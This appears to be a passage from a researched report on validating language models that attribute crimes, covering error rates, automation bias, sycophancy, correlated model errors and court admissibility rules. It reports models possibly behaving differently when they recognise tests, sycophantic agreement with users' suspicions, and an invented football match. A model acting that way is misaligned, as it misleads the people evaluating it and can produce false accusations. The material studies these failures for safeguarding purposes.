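The last row uses the false positive rate that the company with three thieves among 10,000 employees needed for a precision of 90%. To show that a model's rate is below this, an evaluator would need about 90,000 innocent cases without an error. If the model made one error, the evaluator would need about 142,000 cases to support the same claim. Even a model with a true rate of 1 in 300,000, ten times better than required, would have a 26% chance of making at least one error in 90,000 cases.

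The calculation works only if the cases are independent. An evaluator who takes 900 files and rewrites each one 100 times has 90,000 prompts but only 900 separate sets of facts, and the model may make the same mistake on every version of a file. The 143 Houston comparisons have the same problem because they came from at most 51 planted cases and 11 examiners, so their true upper bounds are probably higher than those in the table.

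The evaluator can calculate an upper bound in a similar way when a test has a few errors. PCAST's figure of 1 in 306 for fingerprint examiners is such a bound. It is based on the six false matches in the 2011 study, excluding inconclusive answers, and is about twice the observed rate. A vendor that reports only the observed rate from a small test could make its tool look much safer than the evidence supports.

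### When the model recognises a test

Models, like people, may behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2026, system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, describe some models that show signs of recognising evaluations. The cards do not establish that such a model names fewer innocent suspects during a test than in real work. But if it did abstain more often during a test, the measured false positive rate would be lower than the rate in real work.

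The effect of an obvious test on answers is easier to study in a model than in a human examiner, who may remember a fingerprint seen earlier the same day. A model usually starts each new session with no memory of the last one, so an evaluator can submit a case twice, once as an obvious exercise and once among the day's real files, and compare the answers. This takes many cases and several runs of each, because answers vary from run to run. If the model abstains much more often in the obvious exercises, only the disguised results are a good guide to its behaviour in real work.

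Disguising a test file takes as much attention to detail as it did in Houston. Real case files contain typing errors, duplicate pages and irrelevant emails, so a tidy two-page summary with one clear suspect is easy to recognize as a test. Before using the files, the evaluator could mix them with real ones and ask officers and a separate model to pick out the tests. If neither does better than chance, the files at least have no obvious signs of being tests.

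It is harder to know whether a model has detected that it is being tested. Houston counts a test as recognised only when an analyst reports it, so the count may miss analysts who had suspicions and kept quiet. A model's written reasoning is no more reliable, because it can leave out things that influenced the answer. Even if a model rarely mentions being tested, it may still have detected the tests.

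Planting test cases among real ones also puts the public at risk. An invented suspect may share a name and town with a real person, and an officer who does not know about the test might go to that person's door. Someone outside the investigation has to know which cases are tests and be able to stop them before anyone acts on a result.

### What testing would cost

Laboratories have often cited cost as a reason not to run blind tests. Hundl and colleagues' figures imply that Houston spent about $30,000 on supplies for blind tests in 2018, nearly all of it on blood samples, and about $28,000 on declared tests. They estimate that a programme also needs at least two full-time staff, whose pay is not in those figures. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* reports that Houston managed without a substantial budget increase, but warns that smaller laboratories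 without a quality division would find it harder.

At the one to four dollars per profile that Lermen and colleagues paid, running a language model on 90,000 test cases would cost between $90,000 and $360,000. People's time would cost far more. If an officer spent 15 minutes on each case, the work would take 22,500 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work for one person, and writing the case files would add to that. A single police force is therefore unlikely to run a test this large.

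Forces that use the same model could share much of the work. A national body could run one large study to test whether the method can work. Each force could then plant a few dozen cases a year to check how its officers use it. These two stages match PCAST's distinction between foundational validity and validity as applied. A few dozen cases are too few to establish a low error rate, but they can reveal common failures, such as officers ignoring the answer "unknown".

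The objection about cost is strongest against testing every version of every model on 90,000 cases, but many uses need far fewer. About 3,000 error-free cases would show that a tool wrongly accuses fewer than one innocent person in 1,000. Its answer could then be useful new evidence about one of five people whom detectives already suspect for other reasons. The same result would not justify screening 10,000 employees for three thieves, because at that error rate the tool would also flag about ten innocent people. A police force that can afford only the 3,000-case test can still use the tool when it already has a short list of suspects.

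## Whether a human check catches the model's errors

Human review of every output, which agencies commonly cite in answer to worries about language models, prevents a false accusation only if the reviewer notices the mistake and overrules the model. If a model wrongly names 50 people in a year and reviewers overrule it in 20% of those cases, 40 false accusations remain. At West Midlands Police, none of the people who handled the mention of the invented football match removed it before it reached the safety group.

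### Fingerprint experts and misleading context

When reviewers examine the evidence, they usually know whom their colleagues suspect, and they may already have read the model's answer. Psychologists call it contextual bias when such information distorts a judgement that should not depend on it.

In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) tested five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. The experts had agreed to be tested within the next 12 months but didn't know when. For each expert, the researchers found a pair of prints that the same expert had declared a match in a real case in 2000. A colleague then presented the pair as the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case, which implied that the prints came from different people. The experts were told to ignore this background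 and judge only the prints.

Only one expert declared a match again. Three decided the prints definitely did not match, and one found too little information to decide. Two other experts, who did not know the background story, had confirmed that all five pairs matched.

With only five experts, the result is consistent with a true rate of changed decisions from about 28% to over 99%. The experiment also had no control group that re-examined old prints without the story, so some experts might have changed their decisions anyway. But ordinary inconsistency is unlikely to explain the whole result. In Ulery and colleagues' study of repeated decisions, examiners repeated 89% of their identifications after about seven months. At that rate, the chance that four or more of five experts would change their decisions is about 1 in 1,500.

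The misleading story pushed the experts towards clearing a suspect, so the experiment does not show that context causes false accusations. Later evidence is mixed. In a 2009 experiment, seeing a well-known expert's supposed conclusions along with the prints made fingerprint specialists more cautious. They gave fewer definite answers than specialists without that information, but also fewer wrong ones.

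Dror's experts could not simply ignore what they had heard, and courts face the same difficulty. Calder and colleagues point out that magistrates who rule evidence inadmissible must disregard it when deciding guilt, but it may still influence them.

### People checking a model's answers

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people reviewed suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably.

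Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. About two thirds could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, with a short explanation either way.

People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the assistant solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, although they consulted it only about half the time. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Access to the assistant also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%.

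These figures imply that the assistant would improve people's overall accuracy if it were right more than about 36% of the time, assuming they used a better assistant in the same way. An agency could truthfully report that staff do better with a model than without one, even if those staff accept four out of five of its mistakes.

In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for each right answer and told them immediately whether each answer was right. The share of wrong advice they rejected rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. Investigators seldom get such feedback, because a false accusation may take years to come to light, if it ever does.

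A study of legal work had more encouraging results. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested a tool for Los Angeles debt cases in which the defendant has not responded. A court must still check that the creditor's papers meet legal requirements. The tool, built on GPT-4.1, suggests whether each requirement is met and cites passages from the file. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it. The table shows how often each answer was wrong for four of the seven requirements, and the average for all seven.

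| Requirement | Person alone | Model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim made in time | 22% | 13% | 12% |
| Debtor's address | 15% | 11% | 8% |
| Balance owed | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 10% | 7% | 9% |
| Average of all seven | 12% | 7% | 6% |

The students caught most of the model's mistakes but accepted some that students working alone would have avoided. Students using the model did better than students working alone, mostly because of the model, and the study did not establish that they were significantly more accurate than the model alone.

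The two experiments differ in ways that probably matter. Shaw and Nave's assistant gave wrong answers designed to be tempting and cited no documents, while the law students could compare each recommendation with a quoted passage. The students also had up to ten minutes per case, while the court's staff averaged about four. Unlike a payment date, the culprit's name may not be in the file at all.

Professional experience may help too. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it reviewed but not in four others. Several of the nine used paid online workers who had little reason to check the advice carefully. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Results from online puzzles may therefore exaggerate how often a detective would follow a wrong answer.

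### Vagle's argument about policing

In *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, the legal scholar Vagle (2026) expects police to be vulnerable to "cognitive surrender", Shaw and Nave's term for adopting a machine's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself.

Vagle argues that AI tools give officers a single "best" answer without showing how they reached it or what else the data might support. Officers then have little to check the answer against. Fluent language and company marketing encourage them to see the tool as intelligent and impartial, and its tendency to agree with users increases their trust. When an arrest turns out to be wrong, the department can blame the software, so nobody has a strong reason to check more carefully next time.

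Police arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025 for bank fraud in North Dakota after a face-recognition match. She had never been to North Dakota and could prove she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. She spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges. The software's manufacturer said that trained professionals had to corroborate any match independently.

The case shows that requiring human corroboration does not ensure that it happens. The case is weaker evidence of cognitive surrender, because what the officers thought is unknown. They may have trusted the match too much or skipped work they knew they should do. Face recognition also gives officers a picture to compare, while a language model gives them written reasons.

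The rest of Vagle's evidence about how people treat machines comes from outside policing, including studies of airline pilots and Shaw and Nave's puzzles. He reports no experiment on police officers. His account is plausible, and his point about incentives does not depend on psychology, but he does not estimate how many wrong answers officers would accept.

### How a suspicion comes back as confirmation

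An investigator can also influence the answer she later reviews. In an earlier example, an officer wrote "We think the caretaker did it" before asking a model about the door logs. If that remark leads the model to implicate the caretaker, the officer may take the answer as new evidence.

Models often defer in this way, which is called sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites tests by Wang and colleagues that added statements such as "I believe the answer is X" to questions. When the stated belief was wrong, models from seven families agreed with it in 63.7% of cases on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%.

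A model can do even worse when the user gives a reason for the wrong answer. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that every model tested did worse when the user suggested a wrong answer and justified it than when there was no suggestion. Some of the best performers, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, became highly vulnerable when the user gave a plausible justification written by another model. Newer models may resist such suggestions better.

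A prompt can also be biased without stating an opinion. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) argues that models learn a bias towards guilt from court judgments, because the descriptions of the facts come from the prosecution's account. A police summary that mentions only evidence against the caretaker could have a similar effect.

Batista and Griffiths explain why even a perfectly rational person can be misled. Suppose the model returns three log entries that are consistent with the caretaker being guilty. If the entries were a random sample, and each was three times as probable if he was guilty as if he was innocent, together they would multiply the odds of his guilt by 27. But if the model searched for entries that fit, and could have found three for any employee, then finding them was equally probable whether or not he was guilty, and the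 odds should not change. An officer who does not know how the model selected the entries will become more confident with each one without getting closer to the truth.

An experiment tested this on 557 people using a well-known puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. After each guess, GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence. Someone who guessed "numbers rising by two" might see 8, 10, 12, which fits both that guess and the true rule. Whether participants found the rule after three rounds depended on how the model chose its sequences.

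| How the model responded | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| Random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Instructed to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| Sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Default behaviour | 5.9% |

The differences among the lowest figures could be due to chance, but the gap between random sequences and default behaviour is clear. The default model also raised people's confidence about as much as a model told to flatter them.

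### Remedies for the investigator and the prompt

The simplest remedy is for the officer to write down her own judgement, confidence and reasons before she opens the model's answer. If she changes her mind, a supervisor can see what changed it. Over many solved cases, the agency can count how often the model led officers from a right answer to a wrong one.

In an experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets and members of the public identified aircraft before they saw any advice. They switched to follow wrong AI advice at a rate of 3.9% or 9.0%, depending on the group. Both rates are far below the 79.8% in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but the tasks and ways of counting differ too much to show that answering first caused the gap.

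Under linear sequential unmasking, examiners receive case information in stages. A fingerprint examiner first documents the print from the crime scene, then sees the suspect's print, and records any later change to the first description. The examiner learns information that the comparison doesn't require, such as a confession, only at the end or not at all. For the door logs, one person could remove the suspect's details, and another could review the entries and record what they show before learning whom the police suspect.

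The examiners in Ulery and colleagues' 2011 black-box study also saw each crime-scene print alone first, and they made very few false matches. But all of them worked in that order, so the study does not show how much it contributed to the low rate of false matches.

The investigator can also leave the suspect's name out of the prompt. Telling a model to ignore the name may not work. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and compared the answers with and without the person's race and gender.

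Information about race and gender moved GPT-4.1's log odds of a "yes" by an average of 3.85 across decisions. The shift grew to 4.64 when the model was told to ignore race and gender, and to 9.24 when it was asked what it would have decided without knowing them. It was still 7.25 when the conversation included a redacted version of the case and the model was told to consider only that version. These are large changes in odds, although a model that was already almost certain could shift this far without changing its answer.

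Putting the redacted case into a new session removes the influence completely if the redaction is thorough, because the model never receives the information. When GPT-4.1 wrote its own redacted prompts after being told to ignore race and gender, a third of them still contained pronouns that revealed the person's gender. An investigator could replace the caretaker's name with "Person 4" and still reveal who he is by mentioning his job. Some tasks also need the name, such as linking a suspect to an alias.

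The benefit probably depends on the task, since checking a payment date leaves less room for bias than judging whether someone seems dangerous. When Worledge and colleagues changed defendants' names in 155 debt cases to suggest different races and genders, their tool's average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups.

Asking for evidence against the hypothesis has some experimental support. In Batista and Griffiths' puzzle, contradictory sequences led to more correct answers than the default model did, but random sequences led to even more. An investigator might therefore learn more by asking for every door entry that night, or a random sample of them, than by asking for entries that clear the caretaker. *OBJECTION!* proposes a separate "lawyer agent" that disputes the prosecution's assumptions, and reports that this agent reduces the bias towards guilt. Such an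 agent can also make weak or invented arguments for the defence, so someone has to check those too.

Checking each claim at its source is the remedy closest to the method used in the debt-case experiment. In Worledge and colleagues' tool, the model first selected quotations, the software discarded any it could not find in the file, and the model then wrote its recommendation. This removes invented quotations, but the model can still misread real ones. The study compared the whole tool with no tool, so it does not show how much the citations helped.

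Other research suggests that the form of help matters. Worledge and colleagues cite findings that free-form explanations can make people rely more on wrong answers, while explanations that help them check an answer can reduce this reliance. They also cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students, in which highlighting passages in legal complaints cut the time taken by 30% without a measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

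A reviewer who checks only the cited passages will miss whatever the model left out. If one log entry places the caretaker in the building and another shows that someone borrowed his key card, an accurate citation of the first entry is misleading without the second.

### Why a second model is a weak check

An agency short of staff might use a second model to check the first, but the two may make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

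Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. More accurate models made fewer errors, but those errors were more likely to be shared with other accurate models, even ones from different companies.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

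Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the first and second models accept, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. Suppose the false claims are accusations against innocent people, and the first model accepts 10% of them.

| Second model accepts | Correlation | Both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
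| 15% | 0.26 | 4.3% |

The researchers measured an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. Choosing a second model from a different family therefore helps a little if it is equally accurate, but the benefit disappears if it accepts 15% of false accusations instead of 10%.

Pairing models from different families made little difference in tests by Gorbett and colleagues. They studied 15 models whose internal workings are open to inspection, using simple classifiers to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. Pairs from the same family shared 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another type of classifier, the same-family pairs shared slightly fewer, 8.4% against 8.9%. Larger panels may not help much either. The researchers cite work by Kohli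 in which nine leading models together provided only about as much independent information as two votes.

An officer can weaken the review further by pasting in the first model's answer and reasons, because this gives the second model the kind of plausible justification that misled DeepSeek and Qwen. She should give the second model the original evidence in a new session, without the first answer.

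Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't require knowing the truth. An investigator can ask each model separately about two opposite claims, such as "the caretaker left before 9 p.m." and "the caretaker left at 9 p.m. or later". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both misread the log and consistently give the same wrong time, the check misses the error, and someone has to look at the log.

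## What courts require before machine output is admitted

In cases that go to trial, judges can also keep a wrong attribution from the jury. American judges screen expert evidence with tests developed between 1923 and 2023, mostly for human experts. Judges can use these tests to ask useful questions about a language model, but they have often applied the tests loosely, and the tests may not apply at all when nobody calls an expert.

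### Frye, Daubert and Rule 702

In 1923 James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, wanted an expert to testify that he had passed an early lie detector test. The court refused, ruling that a scientific technique must first have gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". New York, Illinois and several other states still use versions of this test.

Whether a court finds a method generally accepted depends on whose acceptance counts. Bite-mark analysis did well when the field consisted of forensic dentists. For a language-model attribution, the field could be computer scientists, linguists or police analysts. Many people in all three groups use language models every day, but that does not mean they consider the models accurate enough to identify a culprit.

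The Supreme Court replaced the Frye test in federal courts in 1993. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a lawsuit over whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects, it made the judge responsible for deciding whether an expert's method is reliable. The judge can consider:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so;
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and journals have published it;
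- its known or potential error rate;
- whether standards control how people use it;
- whether the relevant field generally accepts it.

No single factor is decisive, and the Court did not set a maximum error rate.

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party calling an expert must show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. An amendment in December 2023 added that the party must show each of these to be more likely than not. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the rules, many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury instead of deciding them first.

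### Applying the Daubert factors to a language model

Suppose a prosecutor calls a linguist who used a language model to attribute a threatening message to the defendant. Her method is testable, since a laboratory can run a black-box study, but the study has to cover the version of the model she used. If the supplier has retired that version before the trial, neither side can test it or repeat her analysis.

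With most language models, a released version does not change as people use it. An agency that keeps a downloadable model on its own computers and switches off the randomness in its answers can therefore usually reproduce an output by rerunning the case. The Justice Department disagrees in a letter reprinted in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *May 7, 2026 Meeting* (2026), arguing that nobody can ever perfectly replicate a machine-learning output because the machine is continuously learning.

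A model's undisclosed training data may include news reports naming the defendant, and it may include little writing by people like him. The Justice Department points out that a party often cannot produce this data, which may belong to another company and include much of the internet. But a linguist can address both concerns without seeing the data, by testing the model on unpublished cases and on authors who resemble the defendant.

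Peer review of a paper covers only the models, prompts and data in that paper. If a linguist used a newer model and wrote her own prompt, a published study of an older model is weak evidence that her result is right.

The error rate has to come from a test that matches the task in the case. The web-searching agent that Lermen and colleagues tested had a precision of 90%, but everyone in that test could be found. A judge would need to know how often the model names somebody when the true author is not among the candidates, and how many test cases that figure comes from. The judge should also ask for the error rate among people like the defendant, for example people who write in a second language if he does.

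The last two factors are also difficult to satisfy. No widely accepted standard specifies how to word the prompt, how many times to run it or what level of confidence is required before the output includes a name. Police forces and companies have adopted language models quickly, but adoption is poor evidence of accuracy, as the wide use of hair comparison showed.

Legal scholars disagree about whether good test results can make up for a method that nobody can explain. Jurs and DeVito argued in 2024 that a judge who can't trace how a neural network reached a match should exclude the match. Feigenson and Carney argued in 2025 that satisfactory independent testing could be enough. They borrow a question from two computer scientists, who ask whether you would rather board an aircraft that has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one that has no explanation but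 has completed 100 flights.

Jurs and DeVito's example shows how testing can mislead. An image program learned to tell huskies from wolves by looking for snow in the background. It would do well on any test in which the same animal always appeared in snow. A language model could similarly learn to attribute threats to whichever candidate makes grammatical mistakes. A test can expose this only if it includes careful writers who made threats and careless writers who did not. Feigenson and Carney thought that nobody had yet published tests of generative AI that would satisfy Daubert.

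### How weak methods passed

These tests did not keep unvalidated forensic methods out of court. In *United States v. Havvard* (2000), a federal judge in Indiana accepted that fingerprint comparison had been tested, on the grounds that courts had relied on it for about a century. But a trial can't measure an examiner's accuracy unless someone knows independently whose print it was.

In January 2002 Louis Pollak, a federal judge in Philadelphia, ruled in *United States v. Llera Plaza* that fingerprint examiners could describe similarities but could not testify that a print came from a particular person. He reversed himself two months later, partly because he had seen no evidence that certified FBI examiners had an unacceptably high error rate. Nobody had properly measured that rate, so the lack of evidence counted in the FBI's favour. In 2004, FBI examiners wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield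 to a print from the Madrid train bombings investigation.

Judges also relied on earlier decisions to admit the same method and trusted cross-examination to reveal its weaknesses. The National Research Council wrote in 2009 that the courts had been "utterly ineffective" at dealing with unproven forensic methods.

A court's decision to admit a language model's attribution would therefore be poor evidence that the method works. An early decision could also influence later cases. The Justice Department worries that if a judge rejected a tool once, every later defendant would cite the ruling. Judging by the history of forensic evidence, prosecutors are at least as likely to cite one favourable ruling for years. With language models, the later cases might involve a different version from the one the first judge considered.

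The 2023 amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 should help because it makes clear that the judge must decide whether the evidence is reliable before the jury hears it, but it cannot help if the prosecution offers the output without an expert.

### The gap that Rule 707 addressed

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses. The committee believes that it does not clearly apply when an officer who merely "pressed the button" tells the jury what the software produced. The evidence may then have to meet only Rule 901(b)(9), which requires a party to show that a process produces an accurate result. To meet this low standard, the party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to reach that conclusion.

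A 2025 appeal, *United States v. Gafford*, shows how little courts can require before admitting machine output. A woman mailed an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, to her own address and followed it to the home of Gafford, who was later convicted of delaying and embezzling mail. She could not explain how the device worked, but the court held that it was enough that she had tested it once by mailing it to her brother.

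An AirTag's location is easy to check, so the ruling may have done no harm. But a single successful trial is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with an error rate as high as 95%. A language model that had correctly named the author of one message would have met the same standard.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules began studying AI evidence in 2023. Its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) recommended publishing a new Rule 707 for comment, which happened that August. The draft covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert but that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it as testimony. A judge could admit this evidence only if it met Rule 702's requirements. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* explains that the committee did not intend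 AI evidence to be judged by the weaker authentication test.

### For and against the draft

Of the 59 written comments on the draft, three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. (One other hardly discussed the rule, and the published breakdown leaves the last comment unexplained.)

Many critics thought the draft rule's wording too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) objected that a computer printout is literally machine-generated. The American Association for Justice (AAJ, 2026), which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, doubted that judges would apply the rule only where the committee intended. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, replied that the rule would not cover an email or a dashcam video because neither is equivalent to an expert's opinion. The critics' concern was still reasonable, because so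 many lawyers misread the draft that judges might have too.

Others feared that the rule would admit too much by letting parties offer AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The American Civil Liberties Union backed the rule but wanted it to always require an expert. It argued that prosecutors often have police officers testify that they used a tool as trained, although the officers do not know how it works. An association of federal magistrate judges preferred to wait and see which problems arose.

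The Justice Department opposed Rule 707. It argued that existing rules, including Rule 702, were adequate and that parties offering AI evidence without an expert had not yet become a problem. At the committee's meeting in May 2026, its representative said the department would prefer to have no Rule 707 at all and that trial judges could already require an expert.

Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, replied that prosecutors were already introducing such evidence through officers and case agents who could not explain it. Judges often rule on it without a written opinion, so the cases do not appear in legal databases. She gave no count, so it is unknown how often this happens. But her answer to the claim about Rule 702 is strong, because that rule governs expert testimony and can do little when prosecutors use other witnesses.

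The department also raised a practical difficulty. People often edit what a model produces, and courts usually admit the result because a person was involved. Under Rule 707, lawyers might have to work out which parts of a report came from the model, which could be impossible afterwards. This is a problem for current practice as well as for the rule, because experiments on automation bias suggest that a person who signs a model's draft has not necessarily checked it.

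The department argued that each laboratory has to test a tool in its own conditions, and called general or independent validation "meaningless". Local tests are necessary, but PCAST's distinction between foundational validity and validity as applied implies that they cannot replace a larger study of whether the method works.

### The decision of May 2026 and afterwards

The committee decided on 7 May 2026 not to advance the rule. It preferred a revised draft that replaced "machine-generated evidence" with "artificial intelligence", dropped the exemption for simple instruments and required notice to the other side. Under this draft, a party would have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

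The revised draft came with a note for judges, which is the committee's most detailed guidance on AI evidence. It recommends asking whether:

- the training data represent the population involved in the case;
- someone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case;
- the system keeps records that let others reproduce or audit the output;
- people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and the other side can get access to it.

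If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party offering the result has not shown it to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe the system's training and by showing that its error rate is low, for example through validation studies. The committee therefore agreed with Feigenson and Carney that testing can replace an explanation, though it would normally require one.

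The changes were so large that the revised draft would need a second round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee planned to hear from lawyers and technologists at its next meeting, which PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) lists for 15 October in Boston. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*, the symposium was to evaluate both the need for Rule 707 and a draft rule on deepfakes.

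The delay did not lead to agreement. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project because of concerns about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rule-making and the difficulty of defining AI. Rule 707 was still a draft without legal force in December 2026.

### Bellin's hearsay proposal

In the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. He has proposed another way to close this gap.

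A judge could still exclude the answer. A defence lawyer could argue that the officer has no personal knowledge of who committed the crime, that the answer is an expert opinion, or that it would unfairly prejudice the jury. These objections fall under different rules, each with exceptions or room for discretion, so judges might rule on them differently.

If the officer had instead testified that a neighbour named the defendant, the neighbour's statement would be hearsay, an out-of-court statement that a party uses to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay unless an exception applies. Under the federal rules, only a person can make such a statement. Bellin proposes extending the definition to statements by artificial intelligence.

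If a court treated ChatGPT's answer as hearsay, the answer would be inadmissible unless an exception applied. One exception covers statements with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, and a prosecutor relying on it would probably have to present test results. Experts could still draw on AI output, since the rules let them rely on hearsay that others in their field would reasonably use.

The hearsay rule can keep a model's untested answer from the jury. The committee thinks the rule is a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This objection is weaker than it looks, because nobody can cross-examine a dead witness either, and that is one reason courts are wary of repeating what the witness said.

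A more serious difficulty is that the exceptions were designed for people. Courts admit routine business records partly because employees have reasons to keep them accurate. A model can repeat the same mistake every night, so routine does not make its output reliable. Suppose a company's model produces a verdict on every employee each night. The company could offer one of these verdicts as a business record, and the employee concerned would have to show that it was untrustworthy. Rule 707 would have left the burden of proof with the company.

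Bellin's proposal also requires a definition of artificial intelligence, which is one of the problems that stalled Rule 707. The proposal's main advantage is that judges and lawyers apply the hearsay rule every day.

### What courts have actually ruled

Few published rulings concern a language model's answer. News coverage often groups them with rulings about other software, altered video or lawyers' invented citations, which raise different questions. Capra's papers for the committee describe most of the rulings below. The ruling on video comes from a Washington State murder case.

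| Case | What the software produced | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Matter of Weber* (2024) | Copilot's check of a damages calculation | Court found the calculation untrustworthy |
| *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight* (2025) | ChatGPT's confirmation of an engineer's opinion | Court allowed the engineer to testify |
| *Jackson v. Nuvasive* (2025) | Scores for patents from two analytics tools | Court excluded the expert's testimony |
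| *State v. Puloka* (2024) | A phone video that AI had sharpened | Court excluded the video |
| *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025) | Invented citations in an expert's declaration | Court excluded the declaration |

Only *Weber* and *Ferlito* are about using a language model's answer to support a conclusion. In *Weber*, a New York dispute over a family trust, an expert had used Copilot to check his figures. He could not remember his prompt, say which sources Copilot had used or explain how it worked. The judge tried Copilot and got different values from the same prompt. The court also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court and got the answer that experts should verify them. The judge held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and that a court should hold a Frye hearing before admitting it.

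The engineer in *Ferlito* concluded that a wood-splitting tool was defectively designed. He asked ChatGPT about it only after finishing his report, and the judge saw "little risk" that this had affected his method. That was a reasonable basis for letting him testify, but it also means ChatGPT's agreement added little to the evidence. Models often agree with a view the user has already expressed.

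Both cases were civil, and a human expert reached the conclusion in each. None of the rulings Capra collected decides whether a jury may hear that a language model named the culprit. *Weber* is the most useful guide, because a police officer who kept no record of the prompt would have the same difficulty as the expert there.

Cases about fake or altered video depend on whether the video is authentic, but an attribution that ChatGPT really produced can still be false. A survey for the committee found that only 15 of 931 responding federal judges had dealt with a claim that evidence was a deepfake.

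### England and Wales

English judges ask whether expert evidence has a sufficiently reliable scientific basis. In 2011 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed an Act of Parliament setting a stricter reliability test. The government declined, but the Criminal Practice Directions now list factors similar to Daubert's, including the quality of the expert's data, the margin of uncertainty and whether other specialists have reviewed the material.

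The Forensic Science Regulator's code, which has had statutory force since October 2023, requires organisations to validate their methods before using them for the forensic activities it covers. A court can take a breach into account, but a breach does not automatically make the evidence inadmissible. The code would probably apply to a laboratory that used a language model to analyse a seized phone, but not to an officer who asked Copilot about football supporters, as happened at West Midlands Police.

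English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, prosecutors had to prove that it was. The change made it harder for sub-postmasters to challenge Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting system, and hundreds were wrongly convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting. In 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to reform the presumption.

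The presumption that a computer was working properly makes little sense for language models. An accounting program adds up figures wrongly when it is faulty, but a language model can invent a football match while working as its developers built it to. Proof that Copilot was running normally that day would not make its answer more likely to be true.

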